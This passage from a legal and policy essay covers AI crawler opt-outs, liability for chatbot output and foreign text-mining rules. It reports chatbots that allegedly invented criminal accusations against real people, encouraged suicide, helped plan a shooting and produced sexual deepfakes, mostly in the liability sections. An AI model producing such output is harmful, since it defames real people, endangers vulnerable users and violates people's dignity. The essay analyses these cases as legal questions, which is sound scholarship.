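The file does not mention Anthropic's ClaudeBot or any crawler that a company introduces later, so the newspaper has to keep up with new names. It also omits CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive from which OpenAI could download the articles. It has no effect on articles that companies copied before October 2023, or on models they had already trained. As *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new protocol, points out, the existing protocol also cannot make a robot obey or prove that a visitor calling itself GPTBot belongs to OpenAI.

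Giving crawlers separate names does not fully separate AI training from other uses. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), a page that ChatGPT opens for a user may still enter the training data as part of that user's chat.

In the same paper's sample, 64.1 percent of robots.txt files contained only rules for all robots. Among sites that named specific crawlers, 19.9 percent named GPTBot and only 4.9 percent named OAI-SearchBot. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the robots.txt files covering 11.6 million items in an image-and-text training set, all from the set's 50 largest sources. The source blocked at least one crawler completely for 91 percent of the items, but blocked every crawler for only 0.6 percent. About 47 percent of the items were off limits to GPTBot, 27 percent to CCBot and 16 percent to Google-Extended. Because there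 were only 50 sources, a few large hosts account for much of these results, and the people whose pictures they host could not edit the files.

Studies disagree somewhat on whether AI crawlers obey websites' instructions. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) describes one study that found moderate compliance, with some violations committed by impostors, and another that found the major companies' crawlers generally obedient. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers pages for about a fifth of all websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around blocks. Perplexity disputed this.

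### How fast sites closed

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured the first wave of refusals by auditing about 14,000 web domains that had supplied three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Roughly 4,000 were the largest sources and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The study used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

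The share of tokens in these datasets that came from sites fully barring at least one AI developer or web archive rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest sources it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and among large news sites it reached nearly 45 percent.

These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counts as closed if it bars a single organization. In the largest C4 sources, sites barred OpenAI from 25.9 percent of the tokens, Anthropic and Common Crawl from 13.3 percent each, Google's AI products from 9.8 percent and Meta from 4.1 percent, but Google's search crawler from only 1 percent. Most early refusals targeted OpenAI, and this helped its less famous competitors.

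The increase came right after OpenAI and Google published their crawlers' names, which is good evidence that many owners had not objected earlier because they had no specific way to refuse. Longpre and colleagues do not treat that earlier silence as consent.

Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4, far more than robots.txt did, and the two often conflicted on the same site. Terms can allow academic research while forbidding commercial training, a distinction robots.txt cannot express, but most crawlers ignore the terms.

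### The crawler that sites could not refuse

Google-Extended did not cover AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began placing above many American search results in May 2024. To write a summary, the system looks up pages relevant to the question and bases its answer on them, a method called grounding. Googlebot had already collected those pages for search. A newspaper could keep its articles out of the summaries only by leaving Google search or by using an older tag that also removed the preview text under its search results.

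The training opt-out was also narrower than its name suggested. In 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president of Google DeepMind, testified that it covered only DeepMind's work, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google's A.I. Training*. Google's search division could still train its own AI features on articles from publishers who had opted out. Google had considered giving publishers more control, including an option to refuse grounding separately from training, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI*.

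### Fewer visitors

Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers, counts how many pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor the company sends back. In June 2025 the figure was about 14 for Google, 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. These ratios are rough because they miss visitors who arrive from apps that do not reveal where a click came from, but missing clicks are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold between Google and OpenAI.

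Better evidence comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, which used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Pew reran the searches in April and found that 18 percent produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and on 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1 percent of visits to pages with one.

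Google shows summaries more often for questions, and someone who asks a simple question may not need to click anything. A follow-up, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), controlled for the length and wording of each search and for differences between people. The gap in clicks remained, but the paper makes no claim about the cause because the study was observational. Some panelists may also have seen different results in March from those Pew found in April.

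Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether the summaries cause people to click less. They recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users, according to the trade site PPC Land, and installed a browser extension that hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 percent and increased searches without any click by 34.5 percent, but did not change clicks on advertisements. People who saw the summaries were no more satisfied with their searches and spent no longer on the sites they visited, although Google had said these visits were of higher quality. The experiment did not include phones, but it is much stronger evidence than Pew's that the summaries themselves keep people from clicking.

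*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) also found that the summaries reduced visits to English Wikipedia articles, by about 15 percent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, an American publishers' group, in which the median member's visits from Google fell 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025. That survey is weaker evidence because the group's members have an interest in the result.

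### Barriers and prices

Publishers and their suppliers have tried to replace the request in robots.txt with firmer controls. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Cloudflare withholds the page, so the block works even on crawlers that ignore robots.txt, as long as Cloudflare recognizes them. The default for these sites changed from opt-out to opt-in, so site owners did not have to change a setting to block AI crawlers.

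Cloudflare also began testing paid crawling, in which a site's owner sets a price per page. When a crawler requests a page without offering to pay, Cloudflare replies with the price and a "Payment Required" code. If the crawler accepts the price and asks again, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site. Crawlers identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, which makes impersonation much harder. At one cent a page, for example, 10,000 articles would cost $100. The payment covers only the visit, however, so a developer that keeps the copy can train on it many times.

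Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which Reddit, Yahoo, O'Reilly Media and others backed in September 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that points to a license. The license can require payment for each crawl or for each AI answer that uses the page. A collective negotiates for many sites, much like the registry that Google's rejected book settlement would have created, except that owners join by choice. RSL cannot make a crawler read the license or make its operator pay, so it still needs a court or a company like Cloudflare to enforce it.

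Others have tried to add terms to robots.txt for stating how content may be used. Cloudflare created a line that can state `search=yes, ai-train=no`. In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to agree on common terms for such preferences, but the group missed its target of finishing by that August. In September 2026 *terms.txt* still listed the lack of an agreed vocabulary among the system's main failures.

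The EU gave robots.txt more force. Its law lets copyright owners reserve their rights against commercial data mining. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and respect other widely used machine-readable signals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused. Regulators can check whether signatories keep this promise, but it covers only crawling by the company or on its behalf, not downloading a dataset that someone else collected.

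### Whether a refusal is a lock

American copyright owners have asked courts to treat robots.txt as a barrier. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI violated this rule by ignoring its robots.txt files. In December 2025 Judge Stein, who is also hearing the consolidated cases against OpenAI, dismissed that claim. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't physically stop anyone.

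In 2007 a federal court in Pennsylvania had treated a robots.txt file as an access control, but in that case the Internet Archive's software withheld old copies of a site whenever the site's file excluded the Archive's crawler. The rulings are consistent if a robots.txt file is an access control only where somebody has built a system that enforces it.

Stein's reading of the statute seems right, but it has an awkward result when combined with *Field v. Google*, the 2006 case about cached pages in which Judge Jones let Google treat a missing tag as permission. Under the two rulings, an owner's silence can count as consent, but an express refusal in a text file doesn't count as a barrier. Owners can still sue over the copying itself, and Cloudflare's blocks are more plausibly technical measures than a text file is.

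### The competition authorities

Publishers who lose visitors to AI summaries do not necessarily have a copyright claim. A summary may take only facts, which copyright does not protect. Publishers have therefore also argued that Google uses its power over search to obtain material for its AI products.

Britain acted first. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, an order dated June 3, 2026, requires Google to let site owners withhold their pages from AI Overviews, its conversational AI Mode and AI training. Google may not lower a site's search ranking in response. Owners will be able to opt out single pages as well as whole sites, although Google has nine months to build the page-level control.

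The order leaves open two of the gaps in robots.txt. Google does not have to remove material its models have already been trained on, and it may still use open datasets that contain pages whose owners opted out. The CMA allowed the use of these datasets because, it reasoned, anyone can use them. It also rejected the simplest remedy, a separate AI crawler that sites could block, because a second crawl of the whole web would add a small cost for each site but a large one in total. Some publishers wanted Google to ask permission first, but the CMA treated its order as separate from copyright policy.

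Google announced on the same day that it would offer the opt-out worldwide, Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* reported. Agarwal and Sen explain why few publishers may benefit. If one newspaper withdraws its report on an election, Google can still summarize other newspapers' reports and place the summary above the links. The newspaper loses its citation and still loses readers who would have clicked its link. Withdrawal would restore visits only if so many publishers left that Google could no longer answer well. The opt-out is more useful for bargaining, if Google needs the publisher's work.

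The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 into whether Google pays publishers too little or sets unfair conditions for keeping their work out of its AI search summaries (Sinico, 2025, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*). The European Publishers Council (2026) filed a formal complaint in February, saying that Google had turned a referral service into an "answer engine". That summer the Commission asked publishers whether they would use the new opt-out and what would persuade them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*).

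AI Overviews reached France on July 22, 2026. French daily newspapers complained to the national competition authority in August, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026), and five other publishing and online business groups complained to the Commission in October. The Commission can fine Google up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026). The five groups released no traffic figures with their statement. The investigation has no legal deadline.

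ICLE, the law and economics center, argues that competition law is the wrong tool because it cannot guarantee payment whenever summaries reduce traffic. This is a good objection to using competition law in place of copyright fees, but it is less persuasive against the British order, which mainly stops Google from requiring sites to allow AI use of their pages in order to appear in search.

### Who has to object

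Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) argues that regulation should address "outputs, not inputs". It says the law should continue to protect training on public web pages, which it calls transformative and non-expressive and compares to an art student finding inspiration in a gallery. It adds that responsible developers should still let owners opt out through robots.txt, and that owners should report any output that copies their work and have it taken down. The paper combines the search engines' opt-out with the notice procedure that Congress wrote for online platforms in 1998.

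Publishers object to having to opt out at all. Digital Content Next demanded in a letter that Common Crawl stop copying its members' sites, arguing that copyright law "is not an opt-out regime", according to beSpacific, a legal research blog. Earlier, in November 2025, *The Atlantic* had reported that Common Crawl's archives still contained articles that publishers had asked it to remove. Common Crawl's director told the magazine that the archive's file format makes deletion impossible. Common Crawl denied misleading publishers.

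The publishers are right about the general rule, but fair use is an exception to it. If training is fair use, a developer can ignore objections, as Turnitin did, and can stop following robots.txt. If training is not fair use, an owner who never wrote a robots.txt file keeps all rights, unless a court infers a license from silence, as Jones did. The opt-out settles the question only for developers who choose or promise to honor it.

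Google's paper ends with the Collingridge dilemma about when to regulate a technology. The dilemma is also an argument against the paper's own proposal. Developers can't easily remove a work from a finished model, so a rule that applies only after a harmful output doesn't undo the earlier copying.

### Who pays when sites close

AI companies that copied the web before 2023 still have what they collected, and the richest can buy licenses for the rest. Newcomers and university researchers have neither advantage. Longpre and colleagues warn that restrictions on crawling will hurt academic work and noncommercial AI as well as the companies that provoked the restrictions.

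The refusals may also make the open part of the web less reliable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that 60 percent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of sites known for misinformation. A developer that obeys these restrictions will therefore collect a larger share of its news from misinformation sites unless it pays the reputable ones. Small sites face a harder choice than large ones because they need to be found. *terms.txt* reports that more than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare can classify come from bots that serve several purposes, so blocking these bots to prevent training can also remove a site from search.

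Site owners who want to keep AI companies from getting their pages secondhand have to block public archives too, even if they don't object to archiving. In August 2025 Reddit restricted the Wayback Machine to Reddit's home page, saying that AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. Longpre and colleagues had used the Wayback Machine's copies to trace how sites changed their rules, and each site that blocks the archive makes that kind of study harder to repeat.

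## Who answers for what AI systems produce, 2023–2026

Besides the disputes over training and crawling, there are disputes over what AI systems produce, such as a chatbot's copy of a song or its invented account of a crime. Developers inherited two defenses. The *Sony* rule protects a company that sells a tool with real lawful uses, and the safe harbors protect a company that carries other people's material. In March 2026 the Supreme Court strengthened the *Sony* defense in *Cox*, the case about an internet provider. But both defenses assume that somebody other than the company did the copying or wrote the words.

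### What *Cox* protects

Over about two years, a firm working for the record labels sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement, according to Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy*. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, describes Cox's thirteen-strike policy, which started with polite requests and ended with closing the account. Over the same period, Cox closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox had lost its Section 512 safe harbor in an earlier case because it had not reasonably carried out a policy against repeat infringers, so it had to argue that it was not liable at all. The jury found Cox liable and awarded nearly $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or about $1 billion.

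Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, or that the service is "tailored to that infringement", meaning it has no substantial lawful use. Thomas found that neither was true of Cox. The company had warned and suspended customers, and knowing that some of them infringed did not amount to intent.

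Ochoa objects that this overlooks the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not know which Betamax buyers would infringe and had no further dealings with them. Cox knew which accounts had drawn repeated notices and billed them every month. Justice Sotomayor wanted to keep other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting, but still voted for Cox because a notice identifies only an internet connection. The infringer might be anyone in the house, a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password or one of many students in university housing.

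Her other complaint was that companies facing no liability have no reason to accept the bargain of 1998. She wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". She is probably right about companies that only carry data, and the law review article *Getting Online Copyright Right* defends the outcome for those companies. Her warning applies less to hosts. As Ochoa points out, a host may be liable directly or vicariously for infringing files on its own servers, and neither requires intent. Section 512 protects against both, so hosts still have a good reason to answer takedown notices.

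The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for infringement by their users. That seems right, but *Cox* helps a company only if a court first decides that the user did the copying.

### One request for song lyrics

Suppose a user gives a chatbot the title of a recent hit song and asks for the lyrics. The model memorized them during training, and the chatbot writes out every verse. The music publisher, which gave no permission, sues the company that runs the chatbot.

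The publisher's simplest claim is direct liability, on the ground that the company itself made the copy. The company would cite *Netcom*, the Usenet case, in which Judge Whyte held that a machine's owner infringes directly only if it causes the copying by some choice of its own. *Field* is an even better precedent for the company, because Google had collected Field's pages itself and Judge Jones still held that the person who clicked the link had made the copy.

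In *Netcom* the user supplied the text, and in *Field* the user chose a page that its author had deliberately opened to Google. Here the user supplied only a song title, while the company chose the training data, built the model and ran the computers that produced the lyrics. A court could reasonably find that the company made the copy, although no rule requires that answer. If it did, *Cox* would be irrelevant, because direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent. The company would then have to rely on fair use for the output, but a complete set of lyrics serves much the same purpose as the original.

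If the court decides instead that the user made the copy, the publisher must rely on secondary liability, a much weaker claim. It must first show that the user infringed, and someone who reads the lyrics once at home may have a fair use defense, as Betamax owners did. Because a general chatbot has many lawful uses, under *Cox* the publisher would also need evidence that the company promoted it as a way to get lyrics without paying.

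The company could also be vicariously liable for its users' infringement. It can supervise them and could filter out lyrics, but liability also requires that it profit directly from the infringement. The appeals court in *Cox* held that a flat monthly fee did not meet that test because customers paid the same whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review this point. A chatbot subscription looks similar. Ochoa expects some lower courts to treat services funded by advertising differently.

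Section 512's safe harbor for hosting does not apply, because this user did not store anything. The one for networks does not apply either, because nobody other than the provider sent the lyrics. The one for links might protect a chatbot that only pointed to a website with infringing lyrics.

The takedown procedure also fits badly. A notice must give the location of the infringing material, but a memorized song has no address to list. It exists as a pattern in the model's weights until someone asks for it, and deleting one reply does not stop the model from producing the song again. The company could filter its output, but that would not qualify it for a safe harbor.

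The comparison between chatbots and video recorders fails on the question of who makes the copy. Betamax owners recorded television programs on their own machines. Sony supplied no programs and took no part in the recording, so the only question was whether it was liable for what they did. A chatbot's operator supplies the words as well as the machine, and the copying happens on its computers. The comparison is closer when a developer publishes a model's weights and people run the model themselves. Even then, if the weights contain copyrighted lyrics, the developer may have distributed a copy.

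### Whether the words come from "another"

Section 230 does not apply to copyright, so it would not protect the AI company in the lyrics case. It could protect a company whose chatbot defames someone or gives dangerous advice, but only if the chatbot's words count as information "provided by another".

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, think it does not cover AI chatbots. Both said in 2023 that they opposed extending its protection to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. In February of that year, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that chatbots fall outside the law, during oral argument in a case about YouTube's recommendations, as GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* recounts. These statements do not bind courts, because legislators' later opinions are not part of a statute and the Supreme Court resolved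 the YouTube case without interpreting Section 230.

The best argument for coverage is that a chatbot is a more elaborate search engine. Everything a model has learned about the world comes from text that other people wrote, and it produces nothing until a user asks. Search engines also select and shorten other people's words, and courts have protected them. *The Statutory Framework*, a guide to the law in this area, lists these points but calls them a minority view with little scholarly support.

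Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that the argument should fail whenever the false statement did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that all human speech rearranges words people have already encountered. If rearrangement were enough for protection, a newspaper columnist could claim that protection too.

That reply works for invented claims but not for accurate quotation. If a chatbot correctly reports what a newspaper said about a politician, and the newspaper was wrong, the newspaper provided the information. Who provided the information may therefore change from sentence to sentence. Suppose a restaurant review site uses AI to summarize its reviews. If the summary repeats a diner's false claim of food poisoning, the site can fairly argue that the diner provided it. If no diner mentioned poisoning, the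 site is in the same position as one whose employee made the claim up.

Techdirt reports that the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content, noting that the linked sources did not contain the false connections. German law has no Section 230 and the ruling is not a precedent in the United States, but an American judge would have to examine the same facts.

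In copyright disputes, developers argue that a model creates something new, as OpenAI did in its 2019 comment to the Patent Office. To claim Section 230 protection, they have to argue that the output is other people's information. The broad versions of these arguments conflict, although a company could say that which argument applies depends on the output.

American courts have so far only partly settled who is liable for what AI systems produce. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges are increasingly reluctant to dismiss cases early when plaintiffs allege that a platform's AI tools materially contributed to unlawful content, citing two suits against Meta. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from suit. Techdirt argues that this removes the law's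 main benefit, the early dismissal of weak cases.

### Defamation by chatbot

In the main chatbot libel cases, the companies have not relied on Section 230. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely reported that someone had accused him of embezzling from a nonprofit. According to *The Statutory Framework*, neither OpenAI in that case nor Microsoft in a similar one, *Battle v. Microsoft*, used that defense.

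In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge reasoned that, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact. The judge also held that OpenAI's work to reduce false output showed it had not been negligent.

The activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google, whose chatbots generated claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on July 24 to dismiss his suit. Google argued that he had not properly alleged damages, publication to other people or actual malice. As a public figure, he has to prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Google did not raise Section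 230 in its motion, and it assumed for that motion that AI output can be defamatory.

Starbuck's best evidence of malice is probably his warnings to Google. He complained publicly to the company in December 2023 and February 2024, and he sent letters to its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements in his suit came after the second letter. Under *Zeran*, AOL could ignore a libel complaint because Section 230 protected it either way. Without that protection, a complaint can become the main evidence against the company.

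Other parts of the complaint are weaker. Starbuck relies on Google's own chatbot for his claims that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him and that Google deliberately designed the system to harm him. Adams accepted both claims for now because a Delaware judge asks at this stage only whether a claim is possible. She rejected Google's comparison with *Walters* because the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. The decision does not show that Starbuck will win, or even that a false answer from a chatbot is libel.

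If notice becomes the test, Judge Wilkinson's prediction from *Zeran* may come true for chatbots. A developer that receives a complaint cannot easily correct one fact in a finished model, so the safest response may be to stop the chatbot from discussing that person at all, which would remove true statements along with false ones.

### Suits over harm to users

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking with fictional characters. Her son had killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive what its chatbots write. It did not invoke Section 230, according to AI Standard of Care, a website about AI liability. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She declined at that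 stage to hold that the output was protected speech, and she allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

OpenAI has invoked Section 230 at least once, in a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a California teenager. His parents sued the company in August 2025, and Semafor wrote that the big question was whether OpenAI would use Section 230. The company listed the law among its defenses that November.

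Plaintiffs try to avoid the issue by suing over the company's own conduct, such as its design choices and advertising. Florida did this on June 1, 2026, when it became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and makes only state-law claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, public nuisance and strict liability for a defectively designed product. The state says ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and helped people plan shootings, while OpenAI has advertised it as safe and reliable.

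Section 230 is least likely to block the advertising claim, because OpenAI wrote its own advertisements, whoever provided the words in a chat. Florida quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and argues that the company's promotions do not mention errors. Such advertising may also weaken the defense that worked in *Walters*, since it is harder to rely on a warning about mistakes if the advertising gives the opposite impression. The claims about deaths are harder to prove, because Florida has to show that ChatGPT's design caused the deaths.

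On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, according to Tech Policy Press. The private firm representing Kentucky in its own chatbot case played a leading role in the opioid and social media litigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

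Whether a chatbot is a product matters in all these suits, because strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. Three suits in a Florida federal court concern the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which the plaintiffs say ChatGPT helped the gunman plan. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that the plaintiffs expected a Section 230 defense, but the arguments that reached the news came from ordinary tort law. OpenAI said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it added that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It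 also raised a First Amendment defense, which one victim's widow disputes.

The factual information argument has some merit, since a library is not liable for a reader's crime. It is weaker if the plaintiffs can show that ChatGPT adapted its advice to a user who had revealed his intentions. Their evidence about the conversations will therefore matter more than whether chatbots generally resemble books.

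### Faked intimate images

Congress reused notice and takedown for sexual images in the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal procedure. A victim sends a signed request that identifies the image, includes information to help the platform find it and states in good faith that she did not consent. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

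The Take It Down Act's removal procedure is stricter than the one for copyright, which is optional. The Federal Trade Commission can penalize a platform that does not meet its duties under the Act. The Act provides no counter-notice for a person whose lawful picture is removed. This makes wrongful removal more likely, though a fake nude that stays online also does much more harm than most infringing copies.

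The takedown duty fits the problem Congress first had in mind, a former partner who posts a private picture, much better than it fits image generators. For example, 200 strangers might each use the same tool to make a fake nude of one woman and post it on the same day. If she needed five minutes to find and report each post, reporting them all would take almost 17 hours. The platform would then have two days to act on each request, and at the same rate strangers would make another 400 images in that time. The duty to remove identical copies would not help, because every image would be different. She also could not report a picture that someone keeps in a private chat.

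Fortune (2026) reported that users of the social network X had shared large numbers of sexual deepfakes made by Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, said that users were altering pictures from her profile. She sued xAI on January 15, 2026. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued over sexual images of them as minors. Their case could test the limits of Section 230, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026).

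xAI has a better Section 230 argument in these cases than Google would have in Starbuck's case, because a user supplied the photograph and asked for the change. But the user did not supply the naked body. If xAI's system produced it, the company is at least partly responsible for creating the image, which is all the statute's definition requires.

Companies that run image generators can prevent fake nudes of real people more easily than anyone else, by refusing requests to undress people in photographs. xAI challenged Minnesota's law against "nudification" tools, but on September 4, 2026, a federal judge declined to block it while the case continues, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*. The judge has not yet ruled on whether the law is constitutional.

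### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle several of these questions by statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could define secondary liability in the Copyright Act, as it has in the Patent Act, or make some of the Section 512 conditions mandatory. Neither change would settle who makes the copy when a chatbot writes out a song. Ochoa doubts that Congress could agree on a bill that satisfied the main interest groups.

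Other proposals deal with AI directly. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to end Section 230 protection for claims over generative AI. In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. That would settle the question OpenAI is contesting in Florida. Congress has passed neither bill.

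The SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious liability proposal of 2026, has the backing of one Republican and was still a discussion draft as of December 4. According to the newsletter Transformer, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and leave stronger state laws in place. That liability rule would apply more easily to an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer than to a chatbot that invents a criminal record for a stranger.

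## Countries that wrote their own rules for training, 2018–2026

While American developers based their arguments on older court cases, Japan, the European Union and Singapore passed laws on copying for computer analysis between 2018 and 2021. All three laws came before ChatGPT, and the people who wrote them were mostly thinking about other technologies.

### Japan's test of enjoyment

Japan has allowed some copying for computer analysis since 2009, earlier than any other country, according to Ueno in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*. A broader debate over whether the country should have a general exception to copyright began in 2007 and ended in 2018 with several flexible exceptions, according to *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes*. The one that matters for AI, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, took effect in 2019.

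Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work in whatever way is necessary, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or to let someone else enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example. AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* defines "enjoyment" as satisfying a viewer's intellectual or emotional desires. Reading a novel is enjoyment in this sense, but using a program to count its word pairs is not. The article covers commercial use and gives owners no way to opt out.

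Article 30-4 comes close to writing Sag's theory of non-expressive use into statute, but it has a limit that the theory lacks. The exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", considering the nature of the work and how people exploit it, according to the Japan Patent Attorneys Association's *Copyright infringement by AI products Eligibility of AI products as works* (2025).

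Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025) explain in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* that Japanese lawmakers wanted to allow uses that would not significantly affect the market for the works. The lawmakers expected machine learning to serve internet search and similar services, according to *Agency for Cultural Affairs releases*, a summary by the law firm Kangxin. So when they approved training, they had in mind tools much like the ones American judges had approved in *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*.

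When image generators arrived, Japan kept the statute and issued guidance on it. The General Understanding, which a government advisory council published in March 2024, makes distinctions that the lawmakers had not needed. Suppose a company trains an image generator on millions of pictures from the web. Article 30-4 generally allows this. The company then trains the model further on 200 drawings by one manga artist so that it will produce close copies of them. The exception no longer applies, because the company now also intends people to enjoy the artist's expression. AXIES's teaching material for Japanese universities lists this kind of intentional overtraining among the excluded uses, along with copying a database that its owner sells for AI training.

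Under the guidance, a model that learns only the artist's general style has learned an idea, which copyright does not protect. Most of the council did not consider it unreasonable prejudice if she lost commissions to the model, though some members disagreed. Judge Chhabria took nearly the opposite view on market dilution a year later.

An owner's objection does not by itself remove Japan's exception. But a developer who gets around a site's block on AI crawlers may cause "unreasonable prejudice" if the site's owner seems likely to sell the contents as a database for analysis. WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* points out that "unreasonable prejudice" is ambiguous and that the guidance does not bind the courts. The vagueness leaves developers less certain, but it also let officials respond to generative AI without a new law. In August 2025 three of Japan's largest newspapers,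 the *Yomiuri*, the *Nikkei* and the *Asahi*, sued the AI search company Perplexity, so judges may have to test the guidance.

### Singapore's computational analysis exception

Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which includes using a work as an example to improve how a computer program handles that type of information. The statute's example is using pictures to train a program to recognize images. Sobel's example of a harmless use, a face recognition program, is of this kind. But the definition also covers training a program on novels so that it writes better, and it doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

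Section 244 allows commercial copying, and owners cannot use a contract to take the permission away. The protection for owners lies in the conditions:

- The copier must have lawful access to the work. Someone who gets around a paywall does not.
- The copier may not use the copy for anything else, or pass it on except to verify results or for joint research.
- The exception generally does not protect someone who knowingly starts from a pirated copy.

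Developers who downloaded pirated books would have violated these conditions. American judges had to assess such downloads under fair use, and they disagreed. The conditions do little for an author whose work is lawfully available to everyone. She can sell only access, so the rule gives her a reason to put her work behind a paywall.

### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends. Under Article 3, research organizations, libraries and museums may copy works they can lawfully access for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot refuse. Under Article 4, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for mining, including for profit, unless the owner has expressly reserved the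 right. For online works, the reservation should be machine-readable.

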